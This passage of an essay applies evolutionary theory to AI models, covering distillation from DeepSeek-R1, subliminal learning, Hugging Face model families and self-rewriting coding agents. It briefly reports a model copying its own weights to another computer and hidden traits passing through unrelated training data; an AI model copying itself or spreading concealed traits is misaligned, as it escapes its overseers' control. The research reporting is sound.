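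The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters gives a reason to single out some causes anyway. Many things are necessary for a trait, but only those that actually differ within a population can explain the differences between its members. Every speedrun network needs electricity, but electricity doesn't explain why one script holds a record and another doesn't. Waters also emphasises causes that, like DNA, can take many forms with many distinct effects. A training script has this property, but so does a dataset.

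Waters's approach suits AI better than a rule that code is always the genotype. It explains why the script deserves special attention in the speedrun, and the choice of data in Dalla Riva's experiment, even though training needs everything else too.

### Counting only weights, or only recipes

Each of the nearly 100 record-setting networks in the speedrun was trained from random weights. If only weights count as inherited, then the speedrun has no heredity, and inheritance can't explain how the record fell from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds. A recipe's advantage can also carry over to networks of a different size. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 script to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a standard test of commonsense reasoning. It cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version.

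Counting only recipes leaves out whatever happens to a particular set of weights. When Qwen copied its own weights to another computer, nobody reran its training recipe, but the new copy could make more. If one of ten training runs turns out unusually well by chance, copying its weights keeps the result, whereas rerunning the script will probably give something closer to the average. A company that has downloaded a model may not have the recipe, because developers often publish weights without the training data.

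Training time affects whether people pass on the recipe or the weights. Speedrun contestants can discard their weights because training new ones takes seconds. A developer whose last training run took months has a strong reason to start the next one from existing weights.

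## Fine-tuning, distillation and retraining: the models derived from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which makes it too large for most people to run, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models that reason in a similar way. It made these by fine-tuning published models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on text that its own models had written, instead of training from random weights. Developers call this distillation, and they call the model that supplies the text the teacher and the model that trains on it the student.

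Each of the six therefore got its weights from one source and much of its behaviour from another, and it isn't obvious which is its parent.

### What the students took from each source

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a dataset of about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 are worked solutions to problems, nearly all in mathematics and programming. A DeepSeek model tried each problem several times, and the company kept only correct and readable attempts. The other 200,000 examples cover tasks such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek took some of them from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

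The table gives each student's percentage score on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils), a set of hard science questions and a programming test. The starting models are those listed in DeepSeek's model card.

| Model | Starting weights | AIME 2024 | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
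| Llama student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics, though it did much worse on science and programming.

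DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps to see how well it could do without a teacher. This version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled one. Both started from the same weights, so the gap must come from the training. The simplest explanation is that the teacher's solutions contained methods that Qwen did not find by trial and error.

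The starting weights seem to have mattered too. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student began from a version of Qwen made for mathematics, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama student began from a general model. After training on the same examples, the Qwen student was better at AIME, the Llama student was slightly better at programming, and they tied on science. A single pair is weak evidence, and these two also differ in size and design, but this is the result we would expect if the Qwen student had kept some of its source's strength in mathematics.

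### Who the parent is

Qwen or Llama could be called the parent, because each student model started with the weights of one of them and fine-tuning only adjusted those weights. The licences follow this line of descent. According to Novita AI's *deepseek deepseek r1*, a copy of DeepSeek's notes for users, DeepSeek describes the small models as derived from Qwen and Llama and lists the original licences of those base models.

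The argument for counting R1 as the parent is that people choose these models over plain Qwen for their reasoning, which came from DeepSeek. Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate allows both R1 and the base model to be parents, because it depends on what was responsible for a similarity in a particular respect. R1 was responsible for the student's style of reasoning, and Qwen or Llama for most of what the student already knew.

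It seems reasonable to count the teacher as a second parent, because the student model stores what it learned in the same weights that came from Qwen. Anyone who copies or fine-tunes the student passes on both contributions without needing the teacher again. A tutor who teaches a child French is not a parent in this sense, because the child can't pass on French through its genes.

The worked solutions used to train the six students came from an earlier checkpoint, so it may still be wrong to name the finished R1 as their teacher. DeepSeek also trained R1 on the same dataset, which makes R1 more like an older sibling. The earlier checkpoint had two sources as well. Its weights came from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and some of its training text came from R1-Zero, whose solutions human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten.

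DeepSeek noticed that the web pages it used to train V3-Base included a significant number of answers by OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. Any developer could have collected the same pages, so it is better to treat those answers as part of V3-Base's environment than to count OpenAI's models among its parents.

### Four tests of reproduction

Training often changes a model without producing a new one, so the next problem is how to tell reproduction from development. The ideas of Lewontin, Griesemer and Godfrey-Smith suggest four tests:

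1. A new individual exists beside the old one, at least for a while.
2. The offspring shares material or structure with the parent.
3. The offspring makes a fresh start, ideally through a bottleneck.
4. Differences between parents reappear between their offspring.

The table applies them to four kinds of training. Continued training carries on with a run and overwrites the weights. Retraining starts again from random weights with an old recipe, perhaps slightly changed, as speedrun contestants do.

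| Test | Continued training | Fine-tuning a copy | Distillation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New individual | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overlap | Nearly complete | Nearly complete | With the starting model, if there is one | Only in the recipe |
| Fresh start | No | No | Partly: the teacher's contribution has to pass through a limited amount of text | Yes |
| Parental differences reappear | Does not apply | Yes, where training leaves them intact | Yes, from both sources | Yes for recipes, no for particular sets of weights |

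Continued training is development rather than reproduction, since there is only ever one model. Sometimes only a file name distinguishes it from fine-tuning. If an engineer trains a model on medical texts and saves the result over the original, there is still one model, but saving it under a new name makes two. Similarly, a hydra, a small freshwater animal, is only growing until its bud breaks off as a separate animal.

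A process that passes the test for overlap tends to fail the test for a fresh start. Fine-tuning carries over a large part of the parent model without starting again, like taking a cutting from a plant, while retraining is more like growing a plant from seed. A developer who retrains can change the size of the network by editing one line of the recipe, and the whole model will develop differently, but fine-tuning usually keeps the design it started with.

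The tests for a new individual and for heredity matter most for evolution, because Lewontin's conditions depend on both. The other two tests, for shared matter and for a fresh start, distinguish kinds of reproduction. Retroviruses evolve even though they share no matter with their offspring, and bacteria evolve even though splitting in half is hardly a fresh start.

The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 pass all four tests only if both R1 and the base model, Qwen or Llama, count as parents. The distilled models overlap with the base model, whose weights they started from, while the bottleneck lies between them and R1, which generated their training data.

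### Where Dalla Riva and Hintze draw the line

Dalla Riva similarly treats a training run as development, and fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as reproduction. A descendant must inherit substantial structure from its parent, but that structure can be the weights, architecture, tokeniser, training recipe or dataset. The definition is this broad because the inherited trait in Dalla Riva's theory is the set of distinctions a model can make, which can be passed on in any of these ways.

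This classification is hard to apply to training in several stages. On the way to R1, DeepSeek produced three intermediate checkpoints by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning always counts as reproduction, these checkpoints are several generations of R1's ancestors. But Dalla Riva defines an organism as a fully trained model with its weights frozen for use, so the checkpoints should count as stages in the development of one organism. In that case, the checkpoint that generated the solutions used to train the six students reproduced before it was an adult. This has a precedent in biology, since some gall midges reproduce as larvae.

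Hintze lists fine-tuning among the ways a language model could reproduce. The model would copy its own weights, fine-tune the copy on a body of text, and pass on a modified version of that text. Hintze did not test this, and calls it "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution because descendants would inherit acquired changes. Dalla Riva and Hintze agree that fine-tuning a copy produces a new model, but disagree about whether a population of such models would be Darwinian.

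Dalla Riva's argument is stronger, for the same reason as with the deliberate changes to speedrun scripts. If models differed in the text they passed on, and some texts led to more successors, Lewontin's conditions would hold. Hintze's label is still a useful reminder that such a lineage could improve quickly with hardly any selection.

### Teaching a child from random weights

DeepSeek's students started from pretrained Qwen and Llama models. Hintze instead distilled a single parent, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, into a child that started with random weights. Hintze first fine-tuned the parent to write out a genome, a program that samples text from a model and trains a child on it. The parent then generated text without a prompt. At each position, the child learned to match the probabilities the parent gave to every possible next token, not only the token the parent had picked. The child also trained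 on the genome at regular intervals.

After training on 2 billion sampled tokens, the child copied the genome almost exactly, and most of its copies worked. Another child, trained on 800 million tokens, produced a genome that was used to train a grandchild.

The parent's knowledge did not carry over nearly as well. Hintze measured it with seven standard benchmarks and calculated

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

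For example, if random guessing scores 25 per cent, the parent 55 and the child 35, the child recovers 10 of the parent's 30 points above random guessing, or one third. The actual child recovered about that much on average. One curve fitted to the results levels off at a recovery of about 0.41, but a straight line fits equally well, so it is unclear whether more text would close the gap.

The child lost fewer of the facts for which the parent's confidence was highest, and it matched the parent most closely on text similar to the parent's own samples. Material the parent rarely generates unprompted is unlikely to be passed on. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

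Based on the average length of its examples, DeepSeek's dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, only around twice as much text as Hintze's child model received. The comparison is rough because the models, texts and tests all differ. But the child's parent, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many as the child, and copying weights carries over the results of such training with almost no computation. DeepSeek's text only had to add a way of reasoning to models whose weights already held a great deal of knowledge.

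### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits that do not appear in its text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes shows a preference for cats too. In a version described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers train the student on 10,000 samples with any obvious reference to the trait removed. They then ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

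Subliminal learning is a cleaner test of heredity than the R1 case, in which all six students learned from the same text, because researchers can alter one teacher and leave another alone. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared each student with controls trained on numbers generated by an unaltered model. A difference between teachers reappeared between their students, even though nobody reading the numbers would see it.

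Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning only when teacher and student shared a base model. They explained mathematically that if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output moves its weights in a similar direction, whatever the output is about. Subliminal learning therefore seemed to offer a test of whether two models were related, since a hidden trait could pass only between models that were.

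Tang and colleagues have since shown that the test would give false positives. They used small models from the Pythia family, some with the same random initial weights and some trained on the same text in the same order. They then counted the student models that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
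|---|---:|---:|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer was strongest when teacher and student were the same model, but it also occurred between models that shared neither initial weights nor training text. In a second family, OLMo, same-model pairs again showed the strongest transfer, but sharing initial weights was no better than sharing training text. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Swapping teacher and student could also change the result greatly, which suggests that transfer doesn't depend only on how closely the two models are related.

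Distillation is less like paternity than like the exchange of DNA between bacteria, which tends to be easier between close relatives but also happens between distant ones. In the original experiments, teacher and student were both versions of one base model, so by weights they were siblings. This common ancestry made the trait easier to pass on, but the student acquired it through the teaching. R1 and its students began from different weights, so any hidden traits probably passed between them only weakly. The students could learn R1's reasoning directly because it was written out in the text.

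Most of these results come from small models and simple preferences, and researchers disagree about them on several points. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights. The trait a student acquires may also not exactly match the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a similar preference instead of the same one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student whose teacher prefers owls may have acquired only the concept of owls and not the preference.

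A model that scores answers may be a third kind of contributor. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model passed on traits merely by scoring a student's answers, though only in some of the combinations tested. DeepSeek used V3 to judge some of the solutions in its dataset, so V3 could in principle have influenced the students this way too.

### A cross between two kinds of parent

An invented example shows how inheritance from two sources would work. A developer has two base models, Ash and Birch, and two teachers, Crane and Dove. Ash scores 80 per cent on a botany quiz, Birch 50, Crane 90 and Dove 60. Before answering a question, Ash writes 3 steps of reasoning, Birch 1, Crane 12 and Dove 4. The developer trains separate copies of each base model on each teacher's worked solutions to arithmetic problems, producing four students.

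| Starting weights | Teacher | Botany score (%) | Steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ash | Crane | 78 | 11 |
| Ash | Dove | 76 | 5 |
| Birch | Crane | 52 | 11 |
| Birch | Dove | 50 | 5 |

Heritability can be estimated separately for each kind of parent, by dividing the difference between the students' averages by the difference between the parents. On botany, students with Ash's weights average 77 and those with Birch's 51:

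- botany, through the weights: (77 − 51) / (80 − 50) ≈ 0.87
- botany, through the teacher: (65 − 63) / (90 − 60) ≈ 0.07
- reasoning steps, through the weights: (8 − 8) / (3 − 1) = 0
- reasoning steps, through the teacher: (11 − 5) / (12 − 4) = 0.75

The students resemble the models that supplied their starting weights in their knowledge of botany, and they resemble their teacher in how they reason. A family tree would need to record both, because the source of a student's weights does not predict how long it reasons, and its teacher predicts very little about its knowledge of botany.

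Suppose buyers care only about botany, so the developer makes three successors from each Ash student and one from each Birch student. If successors resemble the models they came from, the average botany score rises from 64 to 70.5 and the average number of steps stays at 8. If buyers wanted long reasoning instead, and the developer made three successors from each of Crane's students, the average number of steps would rise from 8 to 9.5 and the average botany score only from 64 to 64.5.

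The developer can select for the two traits separately only because it made every combination. If it keeps just the best botanist, the student of Ash and Crane, all later copies will reason in 11 steps, although nobody selected for that. Geneticists call this hitchhiking when it happens to genes that sit close together on a chromosome, and a weight file behaves like a single chromosome that people normally copy whole. To separate the traits again, the developer would need to train the model further or merge its weights with another model's.

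## Model families as units: the family trees on Hugging Face

DeepSeek published the six small models distilled from R1 on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models release their work. A popular model there can have thousands of descendants, because other people fine-tune it, publish the result and fine-tune that in turn. Some of these families have grown much faster than others. If something about the family itself explains the difference, and not only the quality of its models, families might be units of selection too.

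### Parentage from uploaders' tags

In the largest study of these families, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million public models then on Hugging Face. People who upload a model can tag it with the model it came from and how they derived it. The tags distinguish fine-tuned models, quantised ones (copies with rounded weights), adapters (small additions loaded alongside the original weights) and merges of several models.

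The researchers joined these tags into family trees. The tree for one IBM model, Granite 3.1, has 147 models over five generations. Of Granite's 18 children, 5 are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have descendants. Many other trees are also broad and shallow, although some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

The trees depend on uploaders adding the tags. Companies often release each size of a model as a separate base model, so Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as the roots of two families, although Alibaba made both.

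To measure resemblance, they compared the text that describes each model, such as its licence, languages and task, not its weights. They counted how often each term appeared, counted rare terms more heavily, and scored the overlap between two models from 0 to 1. Two fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than two models picked at random.

However, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If a parent has 20 tags and each of its two children changes 5 at random, each child differs from the parent in 5 tags, but the children differ from each other in about 9. If four of the five changes are the same in both children, the children differ in only 2. Laufer and colleagues conclude that people who fine-tune a model tend to change its description in similar ways.

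Some of this likeness may come from the record-keeping, because siblings share the tag that names their parent and the parent doesn't have that tag. The largest families also count most in the averages, since a model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings. Descriptive text is weak evidence about inheritance in the weights, because an uploader could copy a licence and a list of languages onto an unrelated model.

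### Drift in one direction

Several traits changed mostly in one direction. The licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 links between parent and child, usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one, sometimes contrary to the original terms. The restrictive licences included those for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Models that listed many languages had children that listed only a few, most often English. Documentation shrank by about half from parent to child, and about 30 per cent of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

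Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. That may be right, but a consistent change between parents and children is not natural selection. An equation by the geneticist George Price, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, separates the two:

change in the average of Z = Cov(Ω, Z) + E(Ω × d)

Z is a parent's trait, Ω is its number of offspring relative to the average, and d is the difference in the trait between its offspring and itself. The first term, a covariance, measures selection and is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring. The drifts in licences and languages belong to the second term, and would occur even if every model had the same number of children.

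### Family sizes in 2026

The site has grown quickly since the study, and Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Alibaba's Qwen has the most derivatives, but the total depends on the counting method. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's. Alibaba itself claimed more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). By the end of November, Hugging Face's count for Qwen had passed 170,000, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

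In August, Qwen's derivatives made up about 5 per cent of all models on the site, Google's about 3 per cent and Meta's about 2 per cent. However, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that 85.6 per cent of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5 per cent account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* therefore leaves out derivatives with five downloads or fewer, and Qwen's share also grew throughout 2025 by that measure.

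### Descent inferred from outputs

When tags are missing, a model's answers can provide evidence of its ancestry. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They treated each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that two models give to the same continuation, the similarity of the models is

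S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where the sums run over all continuations of all prompts. Two identical models have a similarity of 1. If a single prompt has two continuations, and one model picks them 80 and 20 per cent of the time while the other picks them 20 and 80 per cent of the time, S is 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47.

The researchers gave each model 128 short prompts, 32 times each, and compared the first four characters of the replies. They converted the similarities into distances and built a tree from them using a standard algorithm from genetics.

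They tested this on five models descended from Mistral 7B whose ancestry was public. With prompts from mathematical texts, the method recovered the family tree exactly. Five models can form 105 rooted trees with two branches at each fork, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. With prompts from computer code, the method got the branching right but put the root in the wrong place.

The method grouped most of the 111 open and 45 closed models with their known relatives. It partly mixed the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, probably because their developers trained them on versions of the same web crawl. Shared training data, as well as shared weights, can therefore make models' outputs similar, which would also make R1's distilled students hard to place.

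The method also assumes that ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B is still in use, so when Yax and colleagues included it, the algorithm put it at the tip of a branch, as a relative of its descendants rather than their ancestor.

The distances also predicted about half of the variation in benchmark scores, even for families that the researchers had left out when fitting the prediction. Models that write alike tend to have similar abilities, although shared data could again be the reason.

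### Merging

A family tree gives each model one parent, but a merged model has two or more. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in one fine-tuned child and 0.46 in another, merging the two children gives 0.53. This often works for siblings because both differ only slightly from the same base model. It usually fails for networks trained from different random starting weights, because the weight at a given position may serve a different function in each.

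Merging can combine improvements from separate branches, which repeated fine-tuning of a single line cannot do. Laufer and colleagues compare it to sexual reproduction. They found that merges were much rarer than other derivatives and left them out of their analysis of resemblance, but they expect that if merging becomes popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could become connected in one network.

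Whether that happens depends on which models people merge. Merging two siblings only creates a loop within their tree. Connecting separate trees would require merging models from different trees, and simple averaging is least likely to work for those pairs.

### Good members or a favoured family

A large family is not in itself evidence of selection among families. The biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fast deer from a fast herd of deer. If a herd escapes predators only because each deer runs fast, selection is acting on individual deer. Similarly, Qwen's family could be large because developers choose models one at a time and often find that a Qwen model is the best.

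The analyst firm theCUBE Research instead credits Qwen's growth to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and generally permissive licensing. A family is permissively licensed only in the sense that its members are, but the range of sizes is a property of the family as a whole, since no single model has one.

Palaeontologists debating selection among species disagreed over whether this difference matters. Elisabeth Vrba argued that species selection requires a property that emerges only at the species level. Others, including the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler, replied that any property will do if it affects the species' success in a way that does not reduce to its members' success. A common example is geographic range. No individual snail has a geographic range, but widespread species of snail tend to last longer.

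A wide range of sizes would pass Vrba's test, and a licence would not. The second view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as now widely accepted among scientists, allows either to count but requires evidence about its effects. Biologists look for such evidence with contextual analysis, a form of regression. For models, it could look like this:

number of derivatives = a + b₁ × (the model's own quality) + b₂ × (its family's range of sizes)

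If b₂ is zero, the range makes no difference once quality is taken into account. If b₂ is positive, a model gains from belonging to a varied family, and the family may be an interactor.

Such effects can be large in animals. Breeders who selected individual hens for laying had been getting improvements of about 1 per cent. When they selected whole groups of hens that got along well, production rose by up to 60 per cent in six generations, because how many eggs a hen laid depended partly on the hens around it.

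A model could benefit from its relatives in a similar way. A developer may test an idea on a small Qwen model and then move to a larger one, or choose Qwen because existing software already supports it. Rai describes a cycle in which more users create more derivatives, which attract more users. But this cycle could also magnify a lucky start, so one family could outgrow another without any lasting difference between them.

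Qwen differs from its rivals in quality, licensing, range of sizes and release schedule, so total derivative counts cannot show which of these is responsible. Comparing many families could show this. Laufer and colleagues have published their data, which include licences and derivatives, but someone would have to add measures of each model's quality.

### The better models and the more fertile family

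Even if the family matters, its success can mean two things. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), the philosopher Samir Okasha developed Damuth and Heisler's distinction between two kinds of multilevel selection. In the first, a group's fitness is the average number of offspring its members leave, while in the second it is the number of new groups the group produces.

The two can favour different families. Suppose two families, Oak and Pine, start with ten models each. A daughter family begins when another developer takes one of these models, trains it extensively and releases it under a new name, and other people build on it.

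| | Oak | Pine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average test score | 80 | 70 |
| Derivatives per model | 6 | 4 |
| New models in total | 60 | 40 |
| Daughter families | 1 | 4 |

Oak has better models, and each leaves more derivatives, so Oak has the higher fitness of the first kind. If the derivatives score the same as their parents, the average score rises from 75 among the original models to 76 among the new ones. But Pine leaves four times as many daughter families as Oak. If each daughter family starts at its parent family's average, the five new families average 72. The covariance in Price's equation is therefore +1 when Ω counts new models and −3 when it counts new families. Among coding agents that rewrite themselves, too, the better agents may not be the more successful ancestors.

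Pine's advantage could still come entirely from its individual models. Perhaps each has a licence that lets other developers rename it, and would be just as likely to found a family if it had no relatives. Pine's four daughter families would then result only from its members' separate chances. But if developers founded new families from Pine models because Pine came in six sizes, the family as a whole would have contributed to the advantage.

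### Branching without reproduction

In the trees that Laufer and colleagues drew, a family includes all the recorded descendants of its founder. A family founded from a Pine model would therefore still be a branch of Pine, not a separate daughter family as the example assumes. In 2003, Okasha made this objection to selection among clades, groups that consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade can grow and branch, but it can't have offspring, because any candidate would be part of the clade itself.

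Species can have offspring because biologists don't count a daughter species as part of its parent species. Model families could reproduce in the same way if there were a good reason to say where one family ends and the next begins. A new name or owner could mark the boundary, but that would be more arbitrary than the boundary between two animal species that have stopped interbreeding.

Model families show Godfrey-Smith's three marks of collective reproduction to different degrees. Each tree starts from a single set of weights, which is a very narrow bottleneck. The division of labour is slight. Quantised copies rarely have descendants, but they make the family easier to run and so may attract people who then fine-tune other members, somewhat as the swimming cells of *Volvox* help the cells that reproduce. Integration is weak, since most models would work just as well if their relatives disappeared.

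A company's successive generations of models are another possible case of families reproducing. Only this kind of succession can pass on a family's range of sizes, because a developer who starts a new family from one model gets one size. Alibaba can give each new generation of Qwen the same range as the last by reusing its plans, data and training code. But each generation normally has only one successor, so the families don't multiply, and the series is more like one long-lived individual than a population of reproducing families.

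### Families with open borders

Model families also draw heavily on one another. A tree based on weights groups R1's distilled models with Qwen and Llama and omits their link to DeepSeek. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models, so you can't always infer a model's ancestry from who made it.

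Intermediaries make the borders between families even harder to draw. Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report, publishes versions of other developers' models that are easier to run or fine-tune. A model fine-tuned from Unsloth's copy of Qwen could be assigned to Unsloth, its immediate parent, or to Qwen, its earlier ancestor.

Model families can exchange traits and still undergo selection, just as bacterial strains exchange genes and still compete. Selection among families depends on whether the property that makes a family successful stays mostly within it and passes to its descendants. Shared weights meet this condition fairly well, because a derivative starts with its parent's weights and unrelated models can't easily exchange theirs. Licences meet it poorly, because if a permissive licence was the reason for Pine's success, Oak's owner could adopt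 the same licence the next day. The licence would then be the replicator, spreading from family to family as the Muon optimizer spread between training scripts.

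## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines

On Hugging Face, thousands of people decide which models leave descendants. Since 2025, several research groups have run a comparable process inside a single program, which selects each parent by an explicit rule and records every descendant. The population is a set of coding agents, whose harnesses let them read, write and run software. An agent reproduces by editing a copy of its own harness.

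The idea comes from *Goedel Machines* (2003), in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one agent, which has a fixed model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

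1. A search program picks a parent from the archive, which holds all the working agents so far. An agent's chance of being a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's code and test records and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes the proposed change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
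4. The program tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

The last step tests whether a child can itself reproduce. In the main experiment, about half of the children passed. A child that scores worse than its parent still enters the archive, but one that can't edit code does not. The system therefore avoids the kind of extinction that Hintze's population suffered when sterile mutants took over.

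The model never changes, so a child inherits only the harness. One improvement let agents replace a single passage of a file instead of the whole file. Another made them attempt a task several times and choose the best solution.

To check that the gains came from the harness, Zhang and colleagues ran the best evolved harness with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of reported problems in real software projects, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original harness. With OpenAI's o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. A harness evolved on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, gained only about one percentage point when they switched models. The value of an inherited harness therefore depends on the model that runs it, much as a gene's effect can depend on other genes.

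### Removing self-editing or the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed. The table gives the percentage of tasks the best agent solved on the benchmark subsets used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
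| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On the whole of Polyglot, the full system improved from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The version in the last row has no archive, so each working agent has exactly one successor and there is no choice among variants. This version hardly improved, even though its agents edited themselves.

In one version of the system, the starting agent made every edit, much as Claude made copies of Qwen in Palisade's tests. That version still achieved more than half of the full gain. Letting improved agents make the edits added the remaining 10 or 11 points. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the difference on that benchmark is probably not just luck.

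Always choosing the best agent as the parent also did worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the eventual best agent on SWE-bench scored below their parents, so a program that always chose the highest scorer could have abandoned that line.

### Better coders and better ancestors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appeared in October 2025, addresses this problem. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Ideally, the researchers would choose parents by "clade-metaproductivity", the expected score of the best agent that a clade (an agent and all its descendants) will contain when the search ends. They prove that a program with perfect knowledge of this quantity could behave like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under simplifying assumptions such as proofs that use no resources.

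Nobody can know that quantity in advance, so the system estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

estimate for agent a = tests passed in a's clade / tests taken in a's clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 8 and 7 of 20. Agent B passes 9, and its children pass 13 and 14. A is the better coder, with 60 per cent against B's 45, but when each agent's results are pooled with its children's, A's clade passes 27 of 60 tests (45 per cent) and B's passes 36 of 60 (60 per cent). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose B as the next parent. It chooses partly at random, so clades with few results still get some chances.

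Wang and colleagues compared predictors by how well each correlated with the best average score that any descendant of an agent had reached. They left the branch containing the top-scoring descendant out of their pooled estimate, because its results would otherwise have counted in both the prediction and the score being predicted. The table gives the correlations, with agents weighted by how many test results each prediction used. SICA, an earlier system, always edits the best agent.

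| Predictor | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score used by SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Score used by the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled score of the clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without the weighting, the pooled score's lead on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41.

The search results are less clear-cut. After 800 tests on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent had improved from 40 to 56.7 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent reached 53.3 per cent, two tasks fewer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the computing time, 517 processor-hours against 1,231, but some of that reduction came from testing agents one task at a time and running many jobs in parallel.

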